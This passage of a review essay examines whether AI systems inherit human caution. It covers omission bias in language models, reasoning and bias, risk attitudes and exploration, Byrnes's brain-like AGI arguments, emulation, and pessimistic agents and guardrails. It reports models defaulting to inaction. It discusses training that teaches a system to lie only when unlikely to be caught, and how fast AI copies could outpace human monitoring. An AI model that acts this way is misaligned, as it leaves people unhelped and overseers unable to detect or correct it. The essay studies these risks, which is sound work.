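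This result can be consistent with the finding that pretraining matters most, because the two experiments measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues tested which models have similar patterns across many biases, while Cheung and colleagues tested whether two particular biases were present before and after later training. A base model could influence which biases later training brings out without showing any of them itself. Itzhak and colleagues' main experiment, with OLMo and T5, also used only instruction tuning, without rewards based on people's ratings.

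The comparison covers a single family of models, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive. If it holds more widely, the exaggerated omission bias came from people's ideas about how a chatbot should behave, not from human text or records of human choices. Those ideas can differ a lot from how people behave. Raters may prefer a chatbot that tells them not to interfere, even if they would interfere themselves.

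### Whether inaction is cautious

A language model's preference for doing nothing can be a mistake, even though it looks like caution. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model might advise letting an operation go ahead if someone has already scheduled it, but advise against arranging the same operation if nobody has, even though the patient's condition and the risks are identical.

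A cautious adviser would cancel this operation if they thought it too risky, and arrange it if they thought the untreated illness more dangerous. An adviser who doesn't intervene and leaves the calendar as it is hasn't avoided any risk.

Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a test with 218 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has two versions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. The table shows how often eight models chose inaction both times, action both times, or the same outcome both times.

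| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each family, the larger model (B means billions of parameters) had less omission bias. The researchers selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. The rate of omission bias was 30% on these, compared with about 17% across all 657 dilemmas they chose from. In every dilemma, "no" was also the answer that meant doing nothing, so a model that tended to answer "no" whatever the question would score high for omission bias. The rates in the table probably reflect both omission bias and this tendency.

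Omission bias can be justified. Some moral theories hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. Existing plans can also reflect information the model lacks, such as why someone scheduled an operation. And doing nothing often keeps more options open, because a doctor can still arrange an operation tomorrow but can't undo one. These are good reasons for an AI system to hesitate before interfering with people's arrangements. But they depend on the situation, and a model that prefers inaction regardless will only be as safe as what would happen without it. In an example from Dentella and colleagues, a self-driving car that never changes course hits three pedestrians instead of one.

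They also argue that correcting a cognitive bias means choosing what should replace it, and that the result is not neutral. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash support their concern. It had the least omission bias of the eight models and by far the most bias towards action. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering made them more consistent and reduced omission bias, but that lower omission bias sometimes came with more bias towards action. An engineer who measured only omission bias could therefore end up with a model that intervenes too readily.

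Reasoning models may be more likely to favour action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The answer was yes in 41.5% of responses from GPT-4o and 99.2% of responses from o1-mini, a reasoning model. Results like this can depend heavily on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

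### Whether reasoning removes biases

In 2022, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models, like people, are swayed by the content of an argument when they judge its logic. A year later, Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. These early results suggested that human biases would disappear as models improved.

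Larger evaluations have produced less consistent results. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and analysed more than 2.8 million answers. The models' answers were consistent with a bias in 18% to 57% of cases. Two reasoning models were less susceptible to framing effects than other models but had no comparable advantage with the other biases.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more thinking reduces bias. He gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) 30 of the scenarios from Malberg and colleagues, covering six biases. He compared each reasoning model with a similar model that does not reason, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. He also varied how much text a reasoning model could write before answering.

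The reasoning models were no less biased. GPT-5.1's answers moved by an average of 0.30 of the length of the answer scale when it reasoned, or three options on an 11-option scale, and 0.24 when it didn't. The other model families also moved more with reasoning, but the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both figures are averages over all 30 scenarios. Kraishan measured the movement in each scenario from batches of ten answers, so random variation inflates the averages somewhat.

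Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that ran in the same direction as in humans. Availability bias, which is judging events by how easily examples come to mind, was absent. The other four leaned the opposite way in all seven models, though with only five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. So a framing that sways a person may also strongly affect a model, but in the opposite direction. This may be because models have learned to recognise the classic set-ups and overcorrect for them, though the experiment didn't test this.

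The anchoring result is relevant to resource rationality. In the bus experiment by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, people moved further from their first guess when the penalty for taking longer was smaller. If the models' anchoring also came from stopping too early, more reasoning should have reduced it, but it didn't reliably do so. Telling the models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios (p = 0.057). Anchoring in models may therefore have a different cause from anchoring in people, even though the answers look alike.

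The experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning. GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average, however high the limit, and the Claude model wrote about 620 at most. None of the seven models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

### Human averages and human choices

A language model can be as biased as the average person without making decisions the way any person does. For example, a driver who brakes at random may brake as often as one who brakes at every red light, but a machine that copied the random driver would be dangerous. To tell whether a model matches people's decisions or only their average, researchers must compare individual choices.

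*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that GPT models playing the part of people in simulated conversations reproduced, on average, human status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing option. They did so with little prompting and no information about particular people.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a successor to the dataset behind Centaur, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted each response. Instruction tuning, training for reasoning and training to handle images all made the predictions worse. The average losses were small, at 0.11, 0.14 and 0.07 standard deviations respectively, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct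 comparison.

In the Qwen family, instruction tuning reduced the models' ability to predict people by 0.02 in the second generation and by 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models became better at it. The reduction was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts in reasoning and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

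Later training does not have to reduce a model's resemblance to people. On the Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. But giving a model details about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely improved its predictions of that participant's behavior. A model trained on a lot of text about cautious people may be able to predict roughly how many people would refuse a gamble, but not which ones or when.

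### Losses and sure things

Many psychologists attribute part of people's caution with money to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A common model multiplies each loss by a number, λ, and a widely used estimate of λ for people is 2.25. Leaving aside the model's other parts, someone with this value would need a possible win of more than $22.50 to accept a coin toss that could lose them $10. With λ = 1, they would need a possible win of more than $10.

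*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ, the weight given to losses relative to equal gains, at 0.88 to 1.59 across its models, so they showed little of the loss aversion found in humans. Yet most of the models preferred certainty, choosing a gamble over a sure payment of the same average value only 11% to 38% of the time.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found a λ of about 1 in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. For several models that answered without reasoning first, the fitted equations implied that a larger possible loss made a gamble more attractive. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to represent the task rather than as boldness. An automated system that failed in this way could still take dangerous risks.

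Models can also adopt a bias because they have read that people have it. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models showed more loss aversion when a report described people as loss averse than when it described them as eager for gains. In another experiment, models were told that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred one, and they then valued that currency more. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when favoring that currency would lose money.

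This is a weak basis for caution. If an assistant is careful only because a document in its context describes people as careful, a report about successful risk-takers may be enough to make it bold.

### How models explore

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models with people in two slot machine games. In the first, 45 people played repeated rounds of ten choices between two machines whose average payouts stayed the same. In the second, 31 people made 300 choices among four machines whose payouts drifted over time. The models received the same information in text form.

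The researchers described each player with a softmax rule, but replaced a machine's expected payout with

score = expected payout + φ × uncertainty + ρ if it was the last machine chosen

A positive φ means the player seeks out uncertain machines to learn about them, which researchers call directed exploration. A lower β in the softmax rule means more random exploration. The parameter ρ measures the habit of repeating a choice.

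When choosing between two machines, models that answered without reasoning were more random than people and did not direct their exploration as people did. Reasoning generally made their choices less random and more directed. In its high-reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini explored less randomly than people and favored machines with uncertain payoffs more than people did.

Reasoning helped less in the game with four machines whose payouts drifted. People's φ, the weight they gave to uncertainty, was roughly 0.9 in this game. A machine with an expected payout of 50 and an uncertainty of 10 would score 59, so a person would usually try it before a familiar machine worth 55. Gemini and DeepSeek models still had a negative φ after the researchers asked them to think out loud, so they tended to avoid uncertain machines. People had the lowest regret, which is the loss compared with always choosing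 the best machine, although reasoning brought some models close to them in certain conditions.

These models combined a negative φ, which could be mistaken for caution, with a lot of random choice. For safety, this is nearly the worst combination. Suppose one machine has a score of 60 and another, which represents a harmful action, has a score of 50. At β = 0.17, about the value for people in this game, the player picks the harmful one 15% of the time. At β = 0.05, it does so 38% of the time. A player with the lower β and a negative φ takes more bad risks than a person and also avoids the options it could learn the most from.

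These games offered only gains and losses of points, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how a newer system would explore an open-ended environment where some actions do lasting damage. Behaviour also differs with the kind of task. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of players coordinated over several rounds. People, especially those in larger groups, changed their answers much less often as the game went on. Models often started by changing their answers in nearly every round and generally finished with far more changes than people, even when keeping the same answer could have helped the group.

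### One model in three tests

If language models had inherited a general human caution, a model that held back in one kind of task should tend to hold back in others. GPT-4o-mini appears in three of these studies, which allows a rough check. In the moral dilemmas from Lee and colleagues, it chose inaction in both versions 45% of the time and action in both only 2%. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, it took a gamble over a sure payment with the same average value 57% of the time, the highest rate reported for any model. In the slot machine games, without reasoning, it chose more randomly than people did.

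Across the three studies, the same model was reluctant to intervene, willing to gamble and haphazard in exploring, which is hard to explain by a single inherited trait. An engineer who had seen only its moral advice might have thought it cautious, and would have had no reason to expect the other two results. However, the studies used different prompts, and results from one model can't establish a general rule.

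## Goals, social drives and conditions no human has faced

A machine could learn, explore and weigh evidence as people do and still be dangerous, because people also refrain from harm for reasons that have little to do with how they think. They feel pain, sympathise with others, want their friends' approval and know they could go to prison. If motives and rules like these account for most human restraint, a copy of human cognition would reproduce only a small part of it.

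### The learner and its drives

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a 2022 series he revised in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In one instalment, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, produces useless signals at first and becomes useful only by learning. He calls these parts the learning subsystem. Genes supply its learning rules and large-scale wiring, so it isn't a blank slate. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which works from birth and signals to the learning subsystem what is rewarding.

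The next instalment, *Two subsystems*, explains why similar learners can behave so differently. A squirrel's cortex learns to do what suits a squirrel largely because its steering subsystem rewards different things from a person's. The steering subsystem can also act by itself. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse flee. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might die in its first encounter with a bird. The simulated learners of Mahajan and colleagues had no such protection and did not fear a painful square until it had hurt them.

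Byrnes divides the drives that a steering subsystem could contain into three groups:

- drives that any general intelligence probably needs, such as curiosity
- the other human drives, including compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, pain and fear of spiders
- drives that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance.

He expects developers to copy the learner, add curiosity because the system won't work without it, and then add whatever artificial drive suits their purpose. They would leave out compassion and guilt, because nobody knows how the brain produces them and a system can be very capable without them. This selection would be bad for caution as well as for kindness, because curiosity makes people try unfamiliar things, while pain and fear make them stop.

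Suppose a plan earns a company 10 and costs a stranger 30, and an AI system scores plans with

score = gain to the company + s × effect on other people

Both versions of the system predict equally well that the stranger will suffer. With s = 0, the plan scores 10 and the system carries it out, but with s = 0.5, the plan scores −5 and the system rejects it.

Punishing bad behaviour is a poor substitute for a drive to avoid it. Byrnes's February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* warns that training can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If a lie gains 5 points, and supervisors catch 1% of lies and deduct 100 points for each one caught, lying still gains 4 points on average. A person whose guilt outweighs the 5 points won't lie even when nobody could find out.

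### How good the evidence is

One of Byrnes's reasons for thinking that the cortex and its neighbours start out useless is that newborns may not be using them much. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But he warns that such evidence is hard to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

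Another reason is that different areas of the cortex seem to use roughly the same algorithm, although adults use them for tasks as different as vision and language. Learning would explain how one algorithm can handle such different tasks. However, neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

The third reason is the cerebellum's wiring. Its roughly 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals in ways that look random on a small scale. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so even if it encoded nothing else, it could supply less than a fifth of a bit per cell. Unless the wiring follows some simple rule, the genes can't specify which cell carries which signal, so the cells that receive the mixture have to learn what it means.

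Byrnes finds it most persuasive that he has spent years using this assumption to explain facts about the brain without reaching a dead end. This is weaker evidence for everyone else, because a flexible theory can be made to fit many facts after they are known. He describes himself as quite confident but expects minor exceptions, and in 2024 he withdrew the claim for one region, the pallidum.

Support for Byrnes's synthesis is mixed among researchers. The Asterisk article, whose writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, calls it remarkable. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker to disagree, because they believe that the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. He also expects Tenenbaum, whose Bayesian models of concept learning appeared earlier, to disagree. Other researchers compare evolution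 to pretraining, which would give the cortex useful abilities before birth. If any of these critics are right, a faithful copy of the cortex would have more human traits than Byrnes predicts, possibly including some social ones.

His claim that intelligence doesn't require compassion rests on different evidence. In *Two subsystems*, he describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly but felt no desire to act on the answers. He also mentions a patient known as SM, who lacks an amygdala and has few negative social emotions, yet is generally intelligent. A few cases are enough to show that intelligence without compassion is possible, but they are a poor guide to how a machine would behave, since even sociopaths have some human social instincts and grew up among other people.

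Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into two systems, but he argues that the cortex by itself has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to use a cortex by itself. An AI that acts on its own needs something to determine which results it pursues, so its safety depends on what the developers choose.

### Whether compassion could come without its own drive

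The argument would be much weaker if a brain-like learner developed compassion anyway. In a 2023 essay that *Against empathy-by-default* criticises, Beren Millidge argues that empathy need not have evolved for its social benefits. A learner that predicts its own rewards may extend those predictions to similar situations, including ones in which someone else is hurt. A machine that learned to dislike damage to itself might then also dislike seeing a person injured.

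Byrnes answers that being hurt and watching someone else get hurt aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that look alike, such as tofu and feta. This seems right for a learner with plenty of experience of both situations. Watching a stranger get hurt usually causes the learner no pain, so any sympathy that began as a mistaken prediction should fade as the predictions improve. Millidge's argument is more plausible early in learning. An experiment could test this by giving simulated learners a pain signal and recording whether, and for how long, they avoid hurting others.

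Imitation is another possible source of decency. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless by default, because they get most of their abilities from imitating people who aren't ruthless. He doubts that this will last once AI goes far beyond what people have written. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences as humanity has done, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to keep the ideas that achieve results, and that over centuries this selection would dilute what they had learned from people.

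A commenter objected that people also pursue results, but social instincts restrain them, and a machine might learn this combination by imitation. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone who has learned a subject but not the long process of learning an entirely new one. He accepts that these models have acquired a human trait but predicts that it won't last. Binz and colleagues found that later training makes models less like people, which is consistent with his prediction, but the change was small, and a model can become worse at predicting people's choices without becoming ruthless.

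As of June, Byrnes (2026, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*) still saw good reasons to expect AI far beyond human ability to be scheming and ruthless unless researchers make a breakthrough. This forecast is about systems that don't exist yet, so the behaviour of current models can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Giving a machine human drives

Byrnes prefers a remedy similar to the selective copying that Mineault and colleagues propose, but applied to motives instead of inductive biases. In *Two paths forward*, he suggests that researchers work out how the brain produces social instincts, then improve those instincts and build them into an AI. Developers might strengthen compassion and remove the pleasure people take in others' misfortunes. He thinks separate circuits produce these two, so developers should be able to change one without the other, although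 he expects side effects. Other good and bad instincts may be inseparable.

His theory of these instincts is still incomplete. *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes a reward behind compassion, and *Social drives 2* (2025) another behind the desire for approval. A commenter on the second essay pointed out that approval can sustain a social rule once people enforce it, but doesn't explain how the enforcement began. People even punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. An engineer who installed a desire for approval might therefore get a machine that enforces whatever rules it finds, including bad ones.

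Byrnes argues that a good upbringing can't replace social drives. He points out that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees lovingly from birth sometimes lose limbs to the animals. Even with the right drives, a machine that keeps learning will adapt to the world it works in, as grown children do when they move to a distant city. He considers upbringing secondary but doesn't dismiss it, because extreme neglect does lasting damage to children.

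Such an upbringing may also be too slow. If a brain-like AI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, one after another, would extend that to more than seven months. Developers could shorten this by running conversations with several copies at once and merging the results, or by having the system watch videos. Without such shortcuts, a company that skipped the upbringing would have a large advantage over one that didn't.

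Byrnes also distinguishes two arguments for trusting a machine with human instincts. If the machine were within the normal human range in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from their experience of one another. But its body, its childhood and probably its intelligence would be outside that range, and the copied instincts would be incomplete. Its makers would then need the second argument, which requires a detailed theory of how instincts and experience produce moral behaviour, and nobody has such a theory.

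### Safeguards outside the mind

People with ordinary compassion still commit crimes and fight wars. Baldi and Segerie argue that human intelligence has never been safe and that humanity has survived it through several layers of protection, most of which lie outside the individual mind. The table lists the main layers and how copying and speed would change them for an AI.

| Safeguard | How it restrains people | What changes for an AI |
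|---|---|---|
| Innate empathy | Hurting others feels bad | Exact copies all have it or all lack it |
| Upbringing | Adults set examples and correct children for about 20 years | Developers control the examples better but take only about a year |
| Explicit principles | Parents, teachers and religions teach a few basic rules | Every copy gets the same rules, and a trick that defeats them works on every copy |
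| Social monitoring | Other people notice bad behaviour and step in | A fast system may finish before anyone notices |
| Law and enforcement | Offenders can lose their money or freedom | Shutting down one copy may cost the others nothing |

The first three safeguards work inside the mind once they are in place, so each copy would keep them. The last two depend on other people and would weaken most. If a supervisor checks once an hour on an AI running at 1,000 times human speed, the AI does about half a year of full-time work between checks. Baldi and Segerie suggest having AI systems monitor one another, which would solve the problem of speed, and automatically shutting down systems that go outside set limits.

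Copies of one AI would share their motives as well as their blind spots, which makes monitoring harder still. If 1% of people are dishonest, a company with 10,000 employees will have about 100 dishonest ones and 9,900 others who might report them. If the company instead uses 10,000 copies of one AI that has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the expected number is still 100. But there is a 99% chance that none are dishonest and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are, with no honest colleague to report them.

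Copying has some advantages. Testing one copy reveals far more about the others than testing one employee reveals about their coworkers, and developers can correct a fault in every copy at once. Punishment is the hardest safeguard to adapt to AI, because a system without human concerns would have no reason to fear a fine or a prison sentence.

### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation, the route that requires the least understanding of the brain, would avoid the problem of missing drives because it would copy compassion and fear along with curiosity. In 2011, Shulman and Salamon made a case for emulation as a route to safe AI. Its main attraction is that developers could start from a person whose character they already had reason to trust.

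An emulation would also start out with the person's errors, including slow updating, a tendency to overlook rare losses, and any false beliefs left by a bad first experience. Running it on a faster computer would reduce only the errors caused by limited time.

Bostrom raised two concerns in *Superintelligence* (2014), about partial copies and about altered minds. The first is that research on emulation may reveal how the brain learns long before anyone can copy a whole brain. A developer could then use that knowledge to build a brain-like learner with unfamiliar motives, the outcome Byrnes fears, before emulation, the safer technology, is ready.

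A finished emulation might also differ from its original because of copying faults or deliberate changes. SM lacks only one small part of her brain, and a copy with an equally small fault might pass many tests of intelligence but lack the emotions that made the original careful. Deliberate changes could be as harmful. The owner of an emulated worker would have an obvious reason to make it less tired, distracted and doubtful, but doubt sometimes stops a person from doing harm.

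None of this is close to practical use. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, including how their connections change with experience. As of October 2026, nobody has reported a working emulation of a mouse or human brain.

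### Human safety problems

Even a perfect copy of a kind and sensible person might not stay safe. In two posts from December 2018, listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argued that researchers should worry about whether people act safely, as well as whether machines do. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes his comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" with confused goals and many security holes. On this view, people seem safe because they have passed tests in a very narrow range of situations.

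Machine learning systems often fail under distribution shift and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. If they do have such problems, even an AI trying to help could corrupt those values by accident.

An emulation could face options that its original never had. Most people think it is wrong to end a healthy person's life and harmless to close a computer program. Both judgements would apply if an emulation had to decide whether to delete a copy of itself made ten minutes ago. Its original never had to choose between them, so even a perfect record of that person's past behaviour would not be enough to predict what the emulation would do.

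Emulations could also face faster change than any human has. Societies have often taken generations to decide what they think about a new technology. A group of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks, and people outside would have little chance to object if the group's values drifted. Moral reflection might correct the drift, but it might also cause it, since people have reasoned their way into atrocities that revulsion alone would have prevented.

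A copy of a person would be easier to manipulate than the original. Suppose each new argument has a 0.5% chance of persuading a person to do something terrible. Someone who tried argument after argument on the real person would soon make them suspicious. But someone who stole a copy could restore it to its starting state after every failure. After 1,000 attempts, they would have an over 99% chance of having found an argument that works, and it would probably work on every other copy in the same state.

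### Whether supervision would keep a copy in familiar conditions

One reply is that developers could avoid these conditions by keeping an emulation, or any other human-like AI, at human speed, giving it ordinary work and having people watch it closely. Conjecture's plan to limit its systems to roughly human abilities depended on a similar idea. The reply is fairly convincing for a single emulation in a laboratory, because people have thousands of years of experience with human minds under such conditions.

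Scale makes it much less convincing, even if no individual copy can do anything a person couldn't. Suppose an emulated worker meets an unfamiliar and dangerous situation once in 10,000 working days. One copy working every day at human speed would meet one about every 27 years. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would together meet about one a day. A supervisor able to read everything one human-speed copy wrote could read only a ten-thousandth of the group's output. Other copies could provide enough supervisors, but they would find the same situations unfamiliar and the same arguments persuasive.

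Supervisors who check one answer at a time can also miss gradual effects. In *Human–AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that no one can judge the consequences of an AI's outputs in isolation, because they depend on how people respond over time. Suppose an AI adviser's suggestions are all reasonable, but each one leads the user to rely on the adviser a little more. After a year, the user may accept advice they would have rejected on the first day. The supervisor may also have come to rely on the adviser, and would then see nothing wrong with that advice.

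Competition would also make the limit harder to keep. Byrnes expects companies to replace controlled systems with mostly controlled ones, and then with slightly controlled ones, because caution and human approval slow a system down. He expects similar pressure to replace generous machines with selfish ones. Most of the profit from a human-like AI would come from running many fast copies cheaply, and a developer that kept to one slow, closely watched copy would give that up. Some developers might accept this for a while, but the limit would probably not last unless the law or an agreement between companies also bound their competitors.

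## Building caution in without a human model

Engineers can build caution into a system without modelling people. The safe-optimisation rule that Schulz and colleagues compared with human players is a short piece of mathematics that doesn't depend on research into human choices. Other researchers have worked out cautious rules for far more general systems. If these rules work, engineers don't need to copy human errors to make a system cautious.

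### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns from rewards and is careful about doing anything new. Like Mineault and colleagues, they start from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in advance. They address this by making the agent pessimistic about whatever it doesn't know.

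The agent considers a huge collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It gives each world-model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it then does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover more than a chosen share of its belief, called β.
2. It scores each plan by the reward the plan would earn under the worst of these world-models.
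3. It picks the plan with the best score.
4. It either carries out this plan or lets a mentor choose the next action. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust.

Byrnes's worst-piece rule also uses a minimum, but it rates a plan by its worst part, while this agent rates a plan by the worst plausible account of the world. Suppose the agent runs a factory and must choose between a new process and a familiar one.

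| World-model | Probability | Reward from new process | Reward from familiar process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new process has the higher average reward, 0.68 against 0.57, so an ordinary agent would choose it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps A and B. It scores the new process at 0.2 and the familiar one at 0.5, so it chooses the familiar one. With β = 0.6, it would keep only A and choose the new process.

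To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities. It defers if, under that draw, the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case score plus a random positive amount. Suppose it draws world-model A and the guess that the mentor would use the new process, which would earn 0.9. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 20% of the time. The mentor may then try the new process, and the agent learns from the result. This partly solves the hot stove effect, because the agent can correct a worst-case score that is too low without deciding to take the risk itself.

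### What the theorem covers

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it.

The proof relies on an imaginary disaster. If the event is a release of toxic gas, for example, one of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until gas escapes, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before gas escapes, so the agent always keeps it if β is high enough. Any action that would release gas therefore has a worst-case score of zero, and the agent prefers another action. If every plan scores zero, it defers to the mentor.

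The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gave the true world-model, and c is the disaster model's initial probability divided by the true model's. Suppose w is 0.5 and c is one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent must consider enough world-models to cover all but five billionths of its belief. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w, but it does not raise c, which is small whenever the event is complicated to describe.

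The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's world-models. It also assumes that a program could recognise the event within certain limits on time and memory, since otherwise the agent's world-models might not include the disaster model. An action that leads to a gas leak next year counts as a separate event from the leak, and may be much harder to recognise.

People also have to trust the mentor, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor can cause. If the mentor releases gas by mistake even once, a gas release is no longer unprecedented and the guarantee no longer covers it. So human error can still enter a system that contains no model of human thinking.

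Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the same pessimism could help when the agent isn't sure what its goal is. Suppose operators reward the agent by pressing keys. The agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or only on the key presses. If it acted only on the key-press theory, it might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories would expect seizing the keyboard to earn little in the worst case, because that would not satisfy the operators.

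### Whether a safe version would be useful

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first gas leak may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease. In an online post with the same title as the paper, Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. It might never become much more capable than a person. A reader's comment adds that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances, which would be a serious fault in an emergency.

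Cohen and Hutter give some reasons to expect their agent to perform better than humans. In one simple case, the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. At any level of pessimism, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it does more than copy its mentor. They also suspect that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% certain on the evidence they have. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these patterns, but the gas example needed a β far closer to 1.

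The other obstacle is computation. Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and worries that any practical approximation could lose the safety results. He suggests replacing the full collection of world-models with an adversary, a program that checks each plan by searching for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the plan looks bad. The agent's caution would then be limited by how well the adversary searches.

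### Judging an action by its plausible dangers

A cautious rule can also work as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks another system's dangerous actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate their guardrail with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right, but it can't underestimate the danger if it uses the highest estimate.

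Suppose an AI agent wants to install new software on a hospital's network. There is a 0.9 probability that the software is what it seems, in which case the chance of harm is 0.001. There is a 0.1 probability that it interferes with patient monitors, in which case the chance of harm is 0.5. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the installation if it used the average. If it used the cautious estimate, which is 0.5, it would block it, provided it still counted interference with the monitors as plausible.

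The guardrail has to ignore very improbable hypotheses, or it would block everything. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. In the hospital example, this fraction is 0.1 for the dangerous hypothesis. If α is 0.1 or less, the cautious estimate is 0.5. Any higher α lowers the estimate to 0.001, so a small change in α can reverse the decision.

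The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δ times that prior, the cautious estimate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below the real chance of harm. With a prior of 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005, and with a prior of zero there is no guarantee.

For data drawn independently from an unchanging source, there is a simpler rule, which uses the single hypothesis with the highest value of

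probability of the hypothesis × chance of harm if it is true

In the hospital, the two values are 0.0009 and 0.05, so the rule uses the dangerous hypothesis. With enough data, the estimate will be at least as high as the real chance of harm. But the rule doesn't specify how much data is enough, and real conditions rarely stay the same.

Even this rule has a human counterpart. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests finding dangerous hypotheses with sampling that favours those predicting harm. In the hospital example, this sampling would pick the dangerous hypothesis 98% of the time. He compares the method to a person who hesitates because a plausible catastrophe has come to mind. Lieder and colleagues used a very similar procedure to explain people's exaggerated fear of disasters.

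### A test with exploding slot machines

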